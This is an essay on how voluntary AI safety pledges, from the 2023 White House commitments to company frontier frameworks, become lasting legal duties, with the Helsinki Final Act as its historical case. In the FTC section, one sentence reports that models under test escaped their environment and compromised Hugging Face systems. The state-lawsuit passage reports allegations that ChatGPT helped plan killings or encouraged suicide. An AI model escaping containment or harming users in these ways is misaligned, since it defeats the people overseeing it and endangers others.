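# How Short-Term AI Policy Moves Become Lasting Commitments

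## Pledges, lock-in and option value

Governments and companies often make promises to get through a difficult moment, and some of those promises still constrain them decades later. Much current AI policy began this way, but the pattern is older. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a well-documented example. The Act is a declaration by 35 states, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, that concluded nearly three years of talks on the political settlement of Europe. The Soviet Union had proposed the talks in the 1960s because it wanted the West to recognise its borders, and those of its satellites, as legitimate and permanent.

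To get that recognition, Moscow had to accept clauses on human rights and freedom of movement that Western European diplomats had pressed for, as Preston (2019) recounts in *Heresy from Lesser Voices*, a review of Michael Cotey Morgan's history of the negotiations. Eastern European diplomats warned their Soviet colleagues against the gamble. The Soviet leaders signed anyway, Preston argues, because they thought nobody could enforce the clauses. The legal form of the Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe supported that view, since it was a declaration and not a treaty. Under Principle VII, the signatories pledged to respect "human rights and fundamental freedoms". They also pledged to publish the text at home and make it known "as widely as possible".

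On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov gathered a few activists in the Moscow apartment of the dissident Andrei Sakharov and founded the Moscow Helsinki Group. The National Security Archive (2016) credits the group with inspiring activists across the Soviet bloc. Within eight months the KGB was writing to the party's Central Committee about how to stop the group and its offshoots in Ukraine and Lithuania. The Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* contains translations of these memoranda. Dissidents compiled thick dossiers of violations of the Helsinki Final Act, which other signatories could raise at follow-up meetings, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act* relates. A National Defense University chronology dates the first of these meetings, in Belgrade, to October 1977. Around that time the Carter administration began to raise individual cases in public, which diplomats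 had previously done in private.

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the human-rights norms contributed directly to the end of communism in the Eastern bloc by giving opposition forces a common platform. Preston largely agrees, and traces Gorbachev's reforms more or less directly to Brezhnev's signature. Sempa, in *The Final Act*, another review of Morgan's book, thinks Morgan overstates the subject's importance, though Morgan concludes that the Act did not cause the end of the Cold War.

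The most persuasive account comes from the files of the security services. *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process* (Pap, 2025) summarises the work of Douglas Selvage, who found that the KGB and the East German Stasi had crushed organised dissent across most of the bloc by 1980–82. They could not eliminate the network of supporters abroad, because Western campaigners kept lobbying and the communist governments needed Western economic help and arms agreements. This explains why the activists lost for years. It also explains why Moscow never disowned the Act, which had force because other people had tied its words to things Moscow needed.

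The Soviet side may also have been divided. In *Russia and Europe* (1995), extracts from his memoir, the chief Soviet negotiator, Kovalev, calls the Act's supporters "renovationists" who helped to bring the concept of human rights to the country. He had good reason to remember it that way after the Soviet collapse, but some of the people who persuaded Moscow that the clauses were harmless may have hoped that they would have an effect.

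Moscow accepted the rights clauses to get the borders settled. This was a *tactical move*, meaning a pledge, declaration, rule or announced number that someone adopts mainly for a near-term purpose, such as calming critics or forestalling a law. A commitment's *reversal cost* is what an actor must spend to undo it, in votes, money, legal risk or reputation. Accepting the clauses required little of Moscow in 1975, but by 1980 it could not have renounced them without putting the whole settlement at risk, including recognition of the borders.

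*Lock-in* is a state in which a choice is much harder to undo than it was to make, so it persists even if few people would make it again. *Path dependence* is the process by which early choices make later ones more or less likely, whatever their merits, and it can end in lock-in. Neither term implies that a government keeps its commitments. The Soviet government broke the rights clauses and suppressed the groups that complained, but it could not easily take back its signature.

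### How a commitment hardens

Other people's investments are the best-studied cause of lock-in. The economist W. Brian Arthur asked why one technology sometimes shuts out its rivals, and *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) applied his answer to government. In a simple model of the process, an urn starts with one red ball and one black, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour until the urn is full. Nobody can predict the final mix at the start, but early draws largely determine it and late draws hardly change it.

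Arthur traced such self-reinforcement in technology to high set-up costs, the skill that comes with use, the advantage of doing what others do, and people's habit of backing the option they expect to win. Pierson finds the same forces in laws and institutions. People learn skills that are useful under a rule and form relationships with others who work under it. Pierson distinguishes these investments from sunk costs, which a sensible person would ignore. The investments keep yielding benefits for as long as the rule stands, and under a different rule people would have to make new ones.

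The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that harmful lock-in should be rare, since investors who can see a better long-run option will put money behind it. Pierson replies that politics has no good equivalent of those investors. An official who changes course bears the burden now, while a successor gets the benefit. When an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, in 1981 to address the long-term finances of Social Security, Stockman saw no point in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Pierson allows that governments can sometimes change course by decree, as Britain did in going metric. But in that case switching was fairly easy, and the main difficulty was getting everybody to move at the same time.

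A commitment can also become hard to abandon when nobody has invested anything in it, because going back on it would embarrass the people who made it. *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig 2001) examines why the European Union agreed to admit countries from Central and Eastern Europe. The Community's founding treaty had allowed "any European state" to apply, and for thirty years leaders could praise a united continent without having to admit its eastern half, because the Cold War kept it out. After 1989 the eastern governments asked to join, but only Britain, Denmark and Germany, of the Community's twelve members, wanted an early and firm commitment. The applicants had almost no leverage, because the EU took roughly 40 to 65 per cent of most of these countries' trade, while they accounted for at most about 5 per cent of its members' external trade. So they appealed to the Community's own stated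 ideals, and in March 1998 the EU opened the accession process.

Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment. People who have publicly endorsed a standard, even cynically, cannot openly act against it without losing credibility among those whose opinion they care about, so they stop objecting without changing their minds. An actor willing to look inconsistent can still break the commitment. Entrapment works best when the standard is clear and consistent, because a vague one can be reinterpreted or countered with a competing principle. Schimmelfennig concedes that the evidence has a weakness, because the main sign of entrapment is an absence of objections, which can have other causes. Ukraine's more recent candidacy also suggests a limit to the effect itself. According to The Loop's *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, entrapment deepens the commitment of those already inclined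 to agree but does not convert sceptics.

Lawmakers can also copy a promise into binding law. *Soft law* means written norms, such as pledges, codes and declarations, that no court enforces directly. Abbott and Snidal (2009), in *Pathways to international cooperation*, observe that states usually reach strong cooperation through "way stations" such as non-binding declarations. States are unsure about the problem, their partners and reactions at home, and a weak commitment lets them go only as far as they are ready to. Abbott and Snidal elsewhere define fully hard law as binding, precise and open to interpretation by a third party, a definition that Shaffer and Pollack (2010) adopt in *Hard vs. Soft Law*. A pledge can harden on each of these measures separately, when a legislature makes it obligatory, a regulator replaces a vague phrase with a definition, or a court gains the power to interpret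 it.

Pledges do not harden into law automatically. Abbott and Snidal think that soft law is often "preferable on its own terms", and the Final Act never became a treaty. Shaffer and Pollack argue that powerful states may use soft law to undermine hard law when they disagree about who should bear the costs. A voluntary code can be an early version of a statute or a way to prevent one, and the two may look identical when the code is signed.

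Finally, somebody may set up an organisation to look after the commitment, and the organisation then acquires staff and defenders. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's study of the 58 American voluntary associations that had ever enrolled a large share of the population, usually more than 1 per cent. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least 50 years, and ten were still above it a century or more after their founding. These figures suggest that an established organisation can outlive the conditions that produced it, but they overstate the prospects of a small new office because Skocpol counted only organisations that had already grown large.

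Sometimes the founders intend this. Pierson quotes the political scientist Terry Moe, who observed that politicians afraid of losing power to their rivals deliberately build "structures that even they cannot control". The Helsinki conferences eventually became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe. Orlov's group outlived the state it had set out to monitor and was still working in 2016.

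### Binding oneself and keeping one's options

Hardening can be deliberate and useful. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to settle for $16,000. Simply refusing to go higher convinces nobody, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, promising to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. The buyer would now really refuse a higher price, so a seller who knows of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works because the buyer would lose money by giving in. Pierson gives a political example, in which a monarch who hands parliament control over taxation can end up with a richer country because subjects who no longer fear confiscation are readier to invest.

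But suppose that a rival bidder now offers $17,000 for the house. The buyer would gladly have paid $18,000, but the forfeit raises the total to $23,000, more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the rival gets it. The buyer has given up *option value*, the gain from being able to change a decision after learning more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, set out the idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered choices such as whether to develop wild land. Development is final, but an owner who leaves the land alone can still build on it next year, with better information. A planner who compares the two as if the choice had to be made today will therefore develop too readily.

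The gain Schelling describes comes from what other people do because they believe the promise, while option value comes from what the promiser may learn later. Making a promise hard to reverse is therefore worthwhile when others need the assurance and the facts are fairly stable, but not when nobody is relying on the promise yet and the facts change every year.

A tactical pledge can earn a government hardly any credit when it is made and still limit its freedom of action later, as the Soviet promise on human rights did after 1975. Few people in the West believed the promise at the time. Pap recalls that Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, joked that the Soviets could write the provisions "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make. Snyder's *Jerry, Don't Go* (2009) describes American critics who thought their government had given away too much and asked for little in return.

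### Text, form and effects

People who call a commitment lasting may mean that its text is still in force, that others have copied its form, or that its effects on the world have continued. A commitment can last in one of these senses but not another. The Community's invitation to "any European state" stood in its treaty throughout the Cold War while, as Schimmelfennig notes, the idea of uniting the whole continent all but vanished from policy. Western countries such as Britain and Spain used the invitation to join, but for Central and Eastern Europe the text had almost no effect for three decades. In the Soviet Union, the form spread fast, as activists in Ukraine and Lithuania took up Orlov's device of a small committee holding a government to a document it had signed. The KGB then broke up most of the committees, but their effects continued through the campaigners abroad.

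Each of these has to be undone differently. An author can often delete a text with one decision, but has no power over the copies and would have to persuade everyone who adopted the form to drop it. Nobody can realistically reverse some effects, such as the admission of new member states. An author can therefore withdraw the text of a pledge completely while leaving most of its copies and effects in place.

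The seven cases below span 2015 to 2026. They are the commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023, the companies' own safety frameworks, compute thresholds in AI law, Anthropic's pledge to pause and other withdrawn promises, the safety institutes that came out of the Bletchley summit, voluntary government testing of new models in the United States, and OpenAI's founding promise to be a nonprofit.

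## The 2023 White House commitments and the law on broken promises

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI. Two months later those four companies and Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection accepted eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

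The administration wanted voluntary commitments in place while it worked on rules. The July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The September announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023), described them as a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on the way. The law firm DWT took a similar view in a note to clients, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). It predicted that binding rules would take time and that the commitments would provide "some measure of accountability" until then.

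The companies' motives are less well documented. In the agreed text they acknowledged that thorough testing was essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI", which they needed in the summer of 2023. They probably also hoped to shape any later rules, since the two sides had designed the text to "advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". They risked little by signing, because the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

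### What the companies promised

The eight commitments were to:

1. test major new models before release by attacking them deliberately (red-teaming), using outside experts as well as staff;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies, through a forum or something similar;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal insiders;
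4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways for people to tell that audio or images came from AI;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and appropriate uses of significant new models;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build advanced AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments are much more precise than others. On model weights, the companies agreed to limit access to people whose job requires it, which an auditor could check. On societal risks, they "commit generally" to things like empowering trust and safety teams, and it is hard to say what would count as a breach.

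Where a commitment concerned particular models, it covered only generative models more powerful overall than the "current" industry frontier. The text gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so those models were out of scope. If "current" means July 2023, the commitments now cover nearly every new model from a leading company. If it means the frontier when each model is released, a company that never takes the lead has promised nothing about its models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the White House changed the test in September 2023 to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. That suited companies like Adobe and Salesforce, which were unlikely to overtake OpenAI.

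The companies also said that they "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The end date therefore depends on an event, unlike that of a *sunset clause*, which ends a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. The text does not specify which country's regulations count or who decides whether they cover the same issues. A company that now has to follow European law on some of these subjects could argue that part of its promise has lapsed.

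The promises nevertheless outlasted the rule they were meant to lead to. President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues observe, nobody undid the commitments. They belonged to the companies, so a president could not cancel them with a signature as he could an order. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and considers voluntary commitments by frontier laboratories the weakest design, but includes them because they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems.

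### Whether the companies kept their promises

The White House set up no system for checking compliance, so in August 2025 Wang and colleagues published their own assessment. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using words from the text. Then they searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

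The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group about 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what kind of companies signed, and cannot be used to measure how much signing changed the companies' behaviour.

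Companies scored lowest on security for model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their summary and 22.9 per cent in their detailed results; the scores they list for individual companies fit the lower figure. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect insider threats. Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 per cent, but those that make no audio or image models often got the points automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 per cent.

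A zero in this study means that the researchers found no published evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required the companies to publish anything. A company may also have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its model weights, so the average for weight security, the lowest of all, is also the weakest evidence of what companies actually did. Some of the other scoring was generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

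The two scorers read the same documents but differed on almost a quarter of the scores, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on vague wording in the commitments. In 2024, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* questioned the first seven signatories and got answers from six. Wang and colleagues say the journalist's findings were broadly similar to theirs, with progress on testing and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting.

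### What the text fed into

Officials explicitly linked the commitments to Biden's executive order, announcing it as the next step while they were still collecting signatures. The link to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, which the Hiroshima Process produced under Japan's leadership in October 2023, is harder to establish.

In July 2023 the White House said it would work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". By September it had consulted 20 governments about the commitments, including the other six G7 members, and said the commitments "complement" Japan's leadership of the Hiroshima Process. So American officials had discussed their own text with every other government that would adopt the G7 code. This doesn't establish that the G7's drafters worked from the American wording, and "complement" suggests two parallel efforts.

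Beyond that, the G7 code only resembles the White House commitments. It has 11 commitments, and Wang and colleagues point out that it also covers the security of model weights and transparency reports. But governments worried about the same technology in the same months would probably have listed some of the same precautions anyway. The companies also never signed the G7 code as they had signed up to the White House commitments.

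The commitments may have had a more durable effect on organisations. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to "establish or join a forum", and that month they founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum has since published technical reports, partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments, including those made at the Seoul summit in 2024. Its six members are also the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues. It is unclear from the timing whether the pledge led to the Forum or the companies promised something they had already planned, but the Forum now has its own work and reasons to continue.

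The format was used again on 29 September 2026, when leading AI companies joined President Trump at the White House and signed a pledge to police themselves. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that Trump compared the pledge to a constitution, although its rules were similar to what the companies were already doing. Much of the 2023 text was also similar to what its first signatories were already doing.

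### How a broken promise becomes a legal claim

No court can order a company to keep its commitments to the White House. But Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which include misleading customers, even in statements nobody required the company to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can therefore act when a company publicly describes a practice and then does something else.

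The agency has treated privacy policies this way since the late 1990s. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

In a 1983 policy statement, the FTC set out what it must show to prove deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

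Suppose a developer has signed the commitment on model weights. Its website tells business customers that only staff who need access can reach the weights of their models. A small clinic pays the developer to adapt a model using the clinic's patient notes. Two years later, a former contractor reveals that several hundred contractors could have copied the weights all along, and that managers knew.

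The sentence on the website is the representation. It was false, and the clinic would reasonably have believed it, since it had no way to inspect the developer's systems. The FTC would not have to show that the developer meant to deceive anyone or that a thief had taken the weights. As for materiality, the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers, and a clinic with a duty of confidentiality would care who could copy a model trained on its patients' notes. The signed commitment would help the FTC show that the developer understood what restricted access meant.

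Without the sentence on the website, the FTC's case would be much harder. The developer could argue that it made its promise to the government, about unreleased models beyond the frontier, and that no customer took it as a description of the product. It could also argue that breaking a promise is different from lying. The FTC would have to show that the developer never meant to keep the promise, or kept repeating it after it stopped complying. If the website had merely said "we take security seriously", a court would probably dismiss that as puffery, a general boast that no sensible buyer relies on.

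The law gives companies a reason to write vague pledges, because precise ones are easier to prove false. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments so that the public can check them, but companies' lawyers have good reason to resist them because they can be checked. Deception law deters a company from quietly breaking a promise, but does much less to stop it from withdrawing one openly, since it can legally drop a practice if it first stops claiming to follow it.

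Even one careless statement about safety could put a company under long-term FTC supervision. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order, typically for 20 years, and seek penalties each time the company violates it.

State attorneys general can bring similar claims under their own consumer laws, and several have. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's public statements, including that safety is "core to our mission" and its assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. It then lists cases in which the chatbot allegedly helped people plan killings or encouraged suicide. The assurances to parents are the stronger evidence, since "core to our mission" comes close to puffery. Florida also argues that the harms are substantial, that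 consumers cannot reasonably avoid them and that the benefits do not outweigh them. This is the usual test for an *unfair* practice, which a state can meet without pointing to any promise.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Iowa's attorney general accused the company of "lying to Iowans". OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT. Arkansas went furthest. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state alleges OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while knowing of serious risks. Arkansas wants $10,000 per violation and a court order stopping OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. If a judge granted that order,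 a consumer case about a chatbot would produce a far stricter version of the testing that OpenAI promised in 2023.

Securities law protects a different group, the people who buy a company's shares. Under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, investors must show that the company made a material misstatement knowingly or recklessly. But a company is liable for a material misstatement in its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public, even if it made an honest mistake. Anthropic filed a registration statement in October 2026, so a claim about its safety practices in that document carries more legal risk than the same claim in a blog post.

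### The FTC investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over safety risks. The investigation had begun that summer, before OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 14 October the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

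On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. According to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, a spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but gave no details. The FTC was still gathering evidence before deciding whether to sue. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

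The FTC has not publicly tied the probe to the 2023 commitments or to any other published safety promise. In CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, a spokesperson confirms only that the agency is looking into potential consumer protection violations. The choice of documents is suggestive, because comparing what a company told people with what it did would require both marketing materials and incident records. But the same records would support a claim of unfairness, which requires no promise. A public interest law group has already sued OpenAI for unfairness over the Hugging Face breach.

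FTC commissioners lost their protection from dismissal without cause while the probe was getting under way. When Congress created the agency in 1914, it allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, the court overturned the 91-year-old precedent by six votes to three and ruled that Trump had lawfully dismissed the commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter without cause.

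The ruling changes who can influence the decision to bring a case, since a president may now dismiss a commissioner for pursuing a company or for refusing to. Section 5 and the elements of deception stay the same. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs Trump's new task force on advanced AI. Anthropic has told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demands for testimony appear to support this. They are weak evidence of favouritism, given that OpenAI received the same kind of subpoena. Still, Schelling's house buyer could bind himself only because the person holding the bet would be sure to collect if he broke his commitment. A safety promise is less credible if the federal agency that would punish a breach answers to a president who may want something from the company.

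State attorneys general and shareholders do not answer to the president. If the White House told the FTC to drop its investigation, the nine states that have sued OpenAI could continue their cases.

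## Company safety frameworks that became legal duties

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan. The attorney general can sue a company simply for departing from its own plan. In suits over other broken safety promises, attorneys general usually have to show that the promise misled someone. AI companies invented this kind of plan themselves a little over two years before the law took effect.

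A *frontier safety framework* sets out how a developer will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Most frameworks contain *if-then commitments*, which are promises to apply a stated safeguard if a model reaches a stated capability. For instance, a company might promise to guard a model's weights more closely once tests show that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The White House commitments of 2023 covered both testing and weight security but did not make security depend on test results.

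### How the frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. A few days later, the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

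Each company chose its own thresholds, so the last promise is less drastic than it sounds. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and codes in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) and judged the Seoul commitments to be among the two lightest. It thinks the wording probably came out of negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit.

Ten of the 16 companies had published a framework by the time the Paris summit closed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the South Korean company Naver had done so months before. Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 published theirs that February, though xAI's was only a draft. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu had published nothing that most observers would count as a framework. They faced no penalty, because the commitments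 didn't include one. Four more companies signed the commitments later.

Many of the frameworks were thin. CSIS cites a tracker by the watchdog group the Midas Project, which gave Anthropic a B– for keeping the Seoul commitments and the other leading developers a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Both groups campaign for stricter safety measures and may grade harshly. Even so, companies seem to have adopted frameworks faster than they adopted the testing those frameworks describe.

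### The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced a California bill called SB 1047 in early 2024. Like the laws that came later, it would have required developers to write a safety protocol and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. But it would also have required them to be able to fully shut down a model and any copies. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were, and outside auditors would have had duties too. The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and caused a catastrophe. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

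Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the passage of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, which has the same size threshold for models and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This suggests that narrow scope was not the real obstacle to SB 1047.

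The two bills differed much more in what they required. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Only a handful of bills show this pattern, but events in New York also fit it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. In that form, it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, only after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

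The governors may also have had good reasons to prefer the milder laws. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach keeps options open, since a legislator who doesn't know which safeguards will make sense in two years can require companies to follow a plan and let them revise it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for SB 53. It argues that acting early may entrench bad rules while acting late may leave people exposed, and that the law eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later decisions.

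### What the laws require

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its strictest rules apply to "large frontier developers", which also pass the revenue threshold. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework has to cover. They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

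When it releases a new model, the company must publish a report summarising its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. The law protects staff who work on these risks if they report dangers or violations.

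Suppose a company's framework promises that, before release, outside biologists will test any model that scores above a certain mark on a virology exam. A new model passes the mark, but the tests would take a month and a rival is about to launch, so the company releases the model without them. Under SB 53, the framework, the exam score and the release date would be most of the evidence against the company. Only the attorney general can sue, and could ask for up to $1 million per violation.

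New York's legislature replaced the original RAISE Act with a text very close to California's. Hochul had complained in a memorandum that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the new version on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowers the fines.

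In some respects New York is still stricter than California. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of $3 million each. An office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, at the developers' expense. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each of the ten subjects, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York's wording would give a regulator more grounds to reject a vague framework.

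Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The version of the bill the Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) treats skipping the audit and breaking one's own framework as separate violations.

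The European Union arrived at a similar document by a different legal route. Its AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, but it gives few details. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies them. A company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter agrees to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication would help reduce the risk.

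Signing the code is voluntary, and the Act applies either way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Because the code is not law, the Commission can't fine a company just for departing from its own safety framework. It would have to show that the company had breached the Act, although a signatory that ignored its framework would find it harder to argue that it had complied.

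| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" |
| What they must publish | Framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
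| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028; registration from January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |
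| Fine for breaking one's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the company also breaches the Act |

The three state laws now reinforce one another. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers that compliance programmes built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. These programmes are the kind of investment that Pierson describes. Each new state that copies the text adds little to companies' costs, while a state that wanted a different system would have to make them start again. Repealing one state's law would also do little for a company that still had to write a framework for the other two.

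### Whether company practice shaped the laws

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" publishing frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that not all developers were reporting consistently enough, so the state had to make reporting mandatory. New York's legislators put almost the same sentence into the amended RAISE Act.

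Findings are a legislature's public justification and may leave out the bargaining, but these name a specific practice, and the dates fit. Other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a report from an expert group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The report appeared in June 2025 and recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design their own safety practices and disclose them, and others would check. The following month, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill, and credited the group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

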